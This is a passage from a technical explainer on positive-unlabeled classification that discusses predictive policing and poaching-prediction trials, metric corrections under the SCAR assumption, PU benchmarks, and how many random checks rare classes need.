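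The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US agencies and reported that the software's data included incidents recorded by officers as well as by the public. Four places used the software to predict drug crimes, although the company advised against it. In Elgin, Illinois, the data included arrests at a low-income housing complex along with emergency calls, and the software made 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months. PredPol's founders had acknowledged in a 2018 paper that such algorithms could create a feedback loop.

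The Markup also found high arrest rates in the places with the most predictions. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would accurate predictions of reported crime. Few agencies had records showing whether officers had followed the predictions.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems using crime data from Baltimore. Racial disparities in policing grew in most scenarios, but they did not grow steadily when changes in recorded crime moved police attention to other neighborhoods. The urn model can't reproduce such reversals because its true rates never change.

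### Field trials of predictive policing

Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, whichever was picked at random for that day. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

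The trial could not show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, because it compared the algorithm with analysts in the same police force. It also provides little evidence about feedback from arrests, because the algorithm trained on reported burglaries and car crime, and each division's trial lasted less than a year.

At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the original trial report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

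Other trials gave mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, found strong evidence in only six of 161 studies. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in predicted areas reduced property crime by 31%, but the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports that the reduction was three crimes in three months across three patrolled areas. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department review, rates the program "Ineffective", partly because violent crime rose under two of the three patrol strategies.

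These trials tested whether predictions helped to reduce crime. A system could reduce crime while its records became less representative, or fail to reduce it without any feedback. The R Street Institute reports that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded, but similar predictions are now part of broader police software.

### Snares that only rangers can find

Poaching records are closer to the version of the urn model that leaves out residents' reports. Poachers hide wire snares in vegetation, and rangers record the ones they find on patrol. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) points out that animals can't report poaching, so there are few other sources of reports.

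*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes PAWS, a system that predicts poaching and plans patrols. It divides a park into one-kilometer cells and marks a cell as positive if rangers found signs of poaching there within about three months. A negative is more reliable if rangers walked ten kilometers through the cell than if they walked one. PAWS therefore trains several classifiers and combines their predictions. Each classifier keeps every positive but ignores negatives below a different level of patrol effort.

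Dropping unreliable negatives raised the AUC by 0.10 on average on past records from two Ugandan parks and one in Cambodia. But the test labels also came from patrols, so they may contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. The method can also overstate the risk in lightly patrolled land, because it may drop almost all of that land's negatives while keeping its positives.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, separate poaching from detection more explicitly. If r is the chance of poaching in a cell and p is the chance that one visit detects it, the probability of finding nothing on J visits is

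(1 − r) + r(1 − p)ᴶ.

Suppose the chance of poaching in a cell, r, is 30%, and the chance that a visit detects it, p, is 50%. After one visit with no finds, the chance of poaching is still 18%. After three such visits, it is 5%. The actual model lets p vary with the terrain and the distance patrolled, and uses a neural network to estimate r from the landscape and the previous month's patrols. Those patrols matter because they can deter poachers or push them into neighboring cells, so a check may change a cell's true class as well as its label.

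Kong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model finds most of the recorded poaching with few false alarms. In two Ugandan parks, their model's average area was 7.0% and 10.2% higher than that of the best alternative in each park. They tested it on areas around the cells with the most recorded poaching, so the results don't show how well it predicts poaching where rangers rarely go.

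Field tests can address that question. In an early test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers visited two rarely patrolled areas that PAWS had marked as hotspots. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the rangers found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of past months, but the test had no control group.

Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas with little past patrolling and did not tell the rangers which areas had high predicted risk. The table combines the two Murchison Falls trials and shows the first Srepok trial.

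| Park and predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with finds | Share with finds | Distance patrolled | Cells with finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 54 | 23 | 43% | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 55 | 12 | 22% | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 23 | 3 | 13% | 58 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 42 | 14 | 33% | 104 km | 13.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 111 km | 4.5 |
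| Srepok, low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 84 km | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in each low-risk one, which may explain part of the difference in finds. Rangers found more per kilometer in the medium-risk cells than in the high-risk cells. The Srepok results are stronger evidence for the predictions because rangers spread their effort more evenly there.

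### Sending some checks at random

Xu and colleagues' patrol planner gives less weight to cells where the prediction is uncertain, because rangers prefer patrols that are likely to find snares. But the most uncertain cells are often the ones rangers have rarely visited, so this weighting can leave gaps in the data unfilled. Xu and colleagues note that a park could instead use the uncertainty to choose where to collect more data.

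Random checks are a simpler way to fill the gaps. They give every place a known chance of a visit, whatever its score. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer sent to a random district each day would eventually learn the true rates.

A deployer can choose only some of its checks at random, but adding their results to the old records corrects those records slowly. Suppose the force in the 60–40 example splits 10% of its patrols evenly between the districts and adds all finds to the same records. District A's share of the records will move toward 50%, but the records will have to grow from 100 to about 100,000 before it falls to 55%. If the force instead compares finds per patrol in the random checks alone, the old records don't affect the result. It could also use all the finds and weight each one by the inverse of the chance that a patrol was sent to its district.

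Precise estimates require many random checks. To tell a crime rate of 10% in one district from 11% in another, the force would need about 7,500 random patrols in each district for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Random checks also find few positives when positives are rare. If one case in 200 is positive, 2,000 checks will find about ten, even if they never miss one.

The low-risk patrols in Srepok illustrate what a park gives up by checking areas the classifier rates as low risk, although Xu and colleagues did not choose those areas at random. Rangers covered 84 kilometers there and found nothing. At the rate in the high-risk cells, they would have found snares in about 11 more cells over the same distance. But the patrols did give the park information about land it had seldom checked. If the 36 low-risk cells had been a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence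 that patrols would find snares in less than about 8% of such cells. The share that contain snares could be higher, since rangers miss some.

Random selection corrects v(x), but not d(x). Rangers sent to random cells still overlook snares in dense vegetation, and officers sent to random districts may still treat residents differently. Random checks on people also burden those selected, since a welfare investigation can mean questions about someone's home and bank account when there was no reason to suspect them.

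## How can anyone tell whether such a classifier works?

A modeler tests an ordinary classifier by counting its mistakes on held-out cases whose true classes are known. With only confirmed positives and an unlabeled pool, the modeler can't count false alarms, because a flagged case from the pool may be an unrecorded positive. Under SCAR, where every positive is equally likely to be labeled, the modeler can still estimate most of the usual measures. If the labeling is uneven, the same calculations can favor the worse of two models.

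### Recall, precision and accuracy

Recall is the share of positive cases that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Under SCAR, the share of held-out confirmed positives that the classifier flags is an estimate of recall.

Precision also depends on the class prior. If a classifier has recall r and flags a share q of the population, then

precision = πr / q.

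The rule that marks all wetland on the example map as occupied flags half the region and, under SCAR, 80% of the records. With the true π of 0.5, its precision is 0.80. A modeler who thought the species occupied only a quarter of the region would calculate a precision of 0.40 from the same data.

Counting every pool case as a negative gives a much less useful figure. If the modeler compares 550 records with 4,000 random cells, the rule flags 440 records and 2,000 random cells, for an apparent precision of 18%. Doubling the number of records would raise the apparent precision to 31% without any change to the rule.

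Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, equals

2πr + (1 − q) − π.

Wang and colleagues call the first two terms the proxy accuracy. The last term is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the highest proxy accuracy is also the most accurate, apart from sampling error. For the wetland rule, the proxy accuracy is 1.30 and the accuracy is 0.80. But a wrong π can change which classifier has the highest proxy accuracy. If the modeler assumed a π of 0.25, the wetland rule would have a proxy accuracy of 0.90, lower than the 1.00 for a rule that marked nothing as occupied.

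### Why a perfect classifier scores below 1

The AUC is easier to estimate. Draw one confirmed positive and one pool case at random, and ask how often the positive has the higher score, counting ties as half. With probability π the pool case is itself a positive. Under SCAR the two then come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score higher. With probability 1 − π the pool case is a negative, and the chance is the true AUC. Together,

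AUC against the pool = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC.

A perfect classifier therefore reaches only 1 − π/2, which is 0.75 on the example map. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this formula and invert it:

AUC = (AUC against the pool − π/2) / (1 − π).

Researchers tested the correction on 12 public datasets with known classes, hiding most of the labels at random so that SCAR held. In one dataset, Gas, 34% of the pool was positive. An ordinary classifier's AUC against the true classes rounded to 1.000, but its AUC against the pool was 0.824, close to the ceiling of 0.829.

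The correction depends on an accurate value of π. In one set of bank data, the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.042 on average. Correcting it with the true π reduced the average error to 0.007, but using an estimated π increased it to 0.115. Across all the datasets, however, estimated values usually worked about as well as the true ones.

Mistakes among the confirmed positives lower the ceiling further. If only a share β of them are truly positive, the ceiling is (1 + β − π)/2. If one record in ten were wrong, the map's ceiling would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

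*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) extends the same reasoning to any measure based on counts of right and wrong decisions. It also assumes SCAR.

A modeler doesn't need π to compare classifiers by AUC. In the formula, true AUC rises linearly with AUC against the pool, so the classifier that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other. Wang and colleagues call the AUC against the pool the proxy AUC and recommend it for comparing classifiers.

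Hidden positives cause more trouble if the modeler cares mainly about the top of the ranking. The partial AUC counts only cut-offs with few false alarms, so it depends on the highest-scoring negatives. But the highest-scoring pool cases are the most likely to be positive. On the map, 80% of the wetland is occupied, compared with 50% of the whole region. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) examined a method that treats selected pool cases as negatives during training. On most datasets, the selected cases contained more positives than a random selection would have. On datasets where this excess was larger, the method also tended to fall further behind a version that was given the true negatives.

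### When the usual test picks the wrong model

Now suppose the observers favor roads, as in the original version of the map. One model has learned to predict the records, so its scores are 0.40, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 for the four kinds of cell. The other has learned the true chances of presence, 0.80 for wetland and 0.20 for dry land. The table compares the two models on held-out records and on true presence.

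| Test | Model of the records | Model of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, recorded cells against random cells | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| AUC, occupied cells against empty cells | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Share of the records in its best 2,000 cells | 91% | 80% |
| Share of the occupied cells in its best 2,000 cells | 50% | 80% |

A modeler with only the records would choose the wrong model by either measure, because the same observers made the training and test records. Ten times as many records would produce the same averages with less noise, which would make the wrong choice look more certain.

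One figure in the table is a sign of the problem. Under SCAR, no model could have an AUC against the pool above 0.75, but the model of the records has 0.78. The conversion formula turns this into a true AUC of 1.06, which is impossible. Jain and colleagues replaced such values with 1 in their experiments, but note that impossible values can indicate false assumptions. A modeler would notice the sign only with a good estimate of π. With an estimate of 0.25, the formula would give a plausible 0.87.

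If the labeling probabilities are known, the modeler can weight each held-out record by 1/e(x), as in training. The AUC against the pool then becomes 0.575 for the model of the records and 0.65 for the model of the truth, and the conversion formula gives the correct values of 0.65 and 0.80. But if the modeler has estimated e(x) badly, the same error affects both training and testing, so the test won't reveal it.

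This reversal also happened with real data when Phillips and colleagues compared random and target-group pools without using the recorded absences. The NSA's count of existing targets among its top-scoring phones could have been misleading in the same way.

### Testing on labels that researchers have hidden

Most researchers who propose a new method avoid the problem by starting with data whose true classes they know. They hide some of the positives among the negatives, train the classifier on the result, and test it on cases labeled with their true classes. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 papers from 2002 to 2021 and found that 42 had done this.

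A test in which researchers choose which positives to hide measures the errors exactly, but it doesn't show that the method will work when they haven't made that choice. Most methods do well when the positives are hidden according to the rule the methods assume. Saunders and Freitas also criticize researchers for testing too few conditions. Nine of the 42 papers tested only one share of hidden positives, and another nine tested two or three.

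Twelve of the 51 papers used data with positives that were really unknown, and three of these also used hidden labels. Five papers reported the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, without testing on hidden labels. None of the five mentioned that these figures were estimates relying on SCAR.

Accuracy was the second most common measure in the review, though it is a poor measure of performance on rare classes. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Only five papers reported precision separately and seven reported recall, so a reader often can't tell whether a method misses positives or raises false alarms.

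### Seventeen methods on equal terms

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares 17 methods on four standard datasets, again with hidden labels. One of its main criticisms is that many researchers had used cases that included known negatives to tune their methods, which means choosing settings such as how fast a network learns and when to stop training. Someone with only positives and an unlabeled pool couldn't tune this way, and any known negatives could be used for training.

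Wang and colleagues therefore tuned every method in three ways, using proxy accuracy, proxy AUC and true accuracy. The choice hardly mattered for some methods but made a large difference for one called Holistic-PU. On a set of small photographs, Holistic-PU reached 81.8% accuracy when they tuned it by true accuracy, but 50.2%, hardly better than guessing, when they tuned it by proxy accuracy.

The best way to tune also depends on the goal. When Wang and colleagues tuned the P3MIX-E method by proxy AUC, it ranked the photographs well, with an AUC of 0.926. But its accuracy was 50.0%, the same as marking every photograph positive. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't lower it.

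They also tested two-sample methods on one-sample data, where labeling a positive removes it from the unlabeled pool. If half the population is positive, the remaining pool is 47% positive when a tenth of the positives are labeled, 33% when half are, and 9% when nine tenths are, but a two-sample method still assumes 50%. This explains why six such methods got worse as the number of labeled positives increased.

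The shift also affects the measures. Under SCAR, 42% of the unrecorded cells on the map would be occupied, and the model of the truth would have an AUC of 0.67 against them. Converting this with a π of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.85, but the true AUC is 0.80. For proxy accuracy, Wang and colleagues correct for the shift by measuring q on the positives and the pool combined.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of photographs. Each set has two versions, which use different kinds of object as the positives. Wang and colleagues tuned the methods by proxy accuracy. The "2015 estimator" is the unbiased risk estimator of du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama. "Corrected" means that a copy of the labeled positives went back into the pool during training.

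| Photographs | Best method | Dist-PU, corrected | 2015 estimator | 2015 estimator, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, version 1 | 87.1% (Dist-PU, corrected) | 87.1% | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, version 2 | 79.1% (PUSB, corrected) | 72.6% | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| ImageNette, version 1 | 78.8% (P3MIX-C) | 72.0% | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNette, version 2 | 76.6% (CVIR) | 60.4% | 60.4% | 72.6% |

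A different method won on each version. Dist-PU, a method from 2022, came first on one version and trailed the winner by 16 points on another. With its pool corrected, the 2015 estimator was always within four points of the winner and beat many newer methods. It would have looked much weaker in earlier comparisons without the correction. But the correction lowered Dist-PU's accuracy on the second version of each set.

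These results all come from data in which every positive was equally likely to be labeled, so they don't show how the methods handle uneven labeling. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the same conference, varied both the labeling rule and the share of positives that were labeled, in 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods. But Wang and colleagues point out that it assumed true classes were available for tuning.

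### A statistical test of SCAR

Because so much depends on SCAR, it would be useful to test it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test based on the fact that, under SCAR, labeled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives. Nobody knows which cases make up "all positives", so the test constructs a substitute:

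1. Train a classifier on the labels and rank the unlabeled cases by score.
2. Add the highest-scoring ones to the labeled positives until the set has nπ members, where n is the total number of cases.
3. Give artificial labels to random members of this set, at the same rate as the real labels, and measure how much the labeled members' features differ from those of the whole set.
4. Repeat the third step several hundred times.
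5. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ from the set more than at least 95% of the artificial ones do.

Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the test falsely rejects SCAR at most 5% of the time if the set contains exactly the true positives. Finding that set requires a good value for π and classes that barely overlap. When they made π too high, the set included too many negatives and false rejections often exceeded 5%.

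On the example map, overlap can make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose SCAR holds, with 440 records in wetland and 110 on dry land. To reach 2,000 cells, the test adds the 1,450 highest-scoring unrecorded cells, all of them wetland. The resulting set is 94.5% wetland, while only 80% of the records are in wetland. Random labels would almost never produce such a gap, so the test would reject SCAR.

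In experiments on seven real datasets with artificial labeling, two of the four ways to measure the difference kept the rate of false rejections within 5% on every dataset. Teisseyre and colleagues recommend one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the features one at a time. When the chance of a label rose from 27% to 73% as one feature went from −1 to 1, this version rejected SCAR in every run on the banknote data, but in only 40% of runs on the image segment data and 24% on the breast cancer data. When the more clearly positive cases were more likely to be labeled, it rejected SCAR in 6% of runs on the image segment data, barely above the rate of false rejections.

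A pass is therefore weak evidence, especially with little data, and even unlimited data can't make it conclusive. Suppose observers recorded 30% of the occupied cells beside roads and 25% of those away from them. The scores for the four kinds of cell would be 0.24, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.05. SCAR would be false. But the records and π would be the same if the species were present in 87%, 22%, 73% and 18% of the cells and observers recorded 27.5% of its occupied cells everywhere, so no test on the records could tell the two situations apart.

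Without assumptions about how the classes overlap, the records can refute SCAR only if the proportion of labeled cases within some group exceeds the label frequency c, as it does for roadside wetland in the original example. Even then, rejecting SCAR establishes that the labeling is uneven but is not enough to determine e(x).

### How many random checks does a rare class need?

Checking a random sample of the population avoids these assumptions. The modeler draws cases regardless of their scores or labels, and someone finds out the true class of each. Saunders and Freitas agree that learning the true classes would be ideal, but consider it far too expensive for most applications. They add that anyone who could afford it could train an ordinary classifier instead.

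That objection is too strong for common classes, because comparing two models can take far fewer checks than training one. The two models of the example map disagree about roadside dry land and remote wetland, and no number of additional sightings could show which model is right. A survey of 100 random cells would include about 25 of each type and find the species in about five of the roadside dry cells and 20 of the remote wetland cells, which is enough to choose the right model with high confidence.

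The objection is stronger for rare classes. The table shows how many random checks are needed for three purposes. The last column assumes a recall of about 80%. Measuring that recall to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence requires 62 actual positives.

| Class prior π | To be 95% sure of finding a positive | To estimate π to within a fifth of its value | To estimate recall to within ten points |
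|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 124 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,800 | 1,240 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96,000 | 62,000 |

Precision takes less work to measure than recall, because the modeler needs to sample only the flagged cases. About 100 checks are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points, however rare the class is. But these checks provide no information about the positives the classifier missed.

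A modeler can divide the checks between flagged and unflagged cases and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people have a disease. A classifier flags 2,000 people, including 800 who have it, so its recall is 80%. Checking 500 flagged people would find about 200 cases and give a good estimate of the 800. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged people, because checking 1,500 of the other 98,000 would find only about three cases, each representing about 65 people with the disease. With three finds, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 570, which would put recall between 58% and 95%.

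The checks must also be accurate. If random audits catch only 70% of fraud and find it in 1% of cases, the true rate is about 1.4%. If auditors overlook the same subtle frauds that the classifier scores low, the estimated recall will be too high. The model in *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) allows for audits that miss fraud but assumes every fraud is equally likely to be missed.

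### Planned surveys and second sources

Planned surveys that record absences can also show which model is better, even if the sites are chosen unevenly. Site size still matters, though. The surveyed plots in *SAGE* have a median area of 100 square meters, so a species missing from a plot may live elsewhere in the same square kilometer.

A second source of confirmed positives can also help if its gaps are unrelated to those in the first. Suppose an eye hospital gives the clinic with 300 recorded diabetics a list of 100 clinic patients it knows to be diabetic, and the clinic has already recorded 60 of them as diabetic. If the list is a fair sample of the clinic's diabetics, the label frequency c is about 0.6, so the clinic has about 500 diabetics. The share of the 100 that a classifier flags also estimates its recall, even if the clinic's own records are biased.

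But people who visit an eye hospital may also see their doctor more often. In the version of the clinic with uneven check-ups, the half of diabetics who attend regularly have a 90% chance of a recorded diagnosis, and the other half have a 30% chance. If 80 of the 100 people on the list are regular attenders, about 78 of the 100 will have a recorded diagnosis. The clinic would then estimate that it has 385 diabetics instead of 500, and a classifier that overlooks people who avoid doctors would seem better than it is. Testing the blood of randomly chosen patients would avoid this bias, but only 5% of patients are diabetic, so the clinic would need about 1,240 tests to find 62 diabetics.
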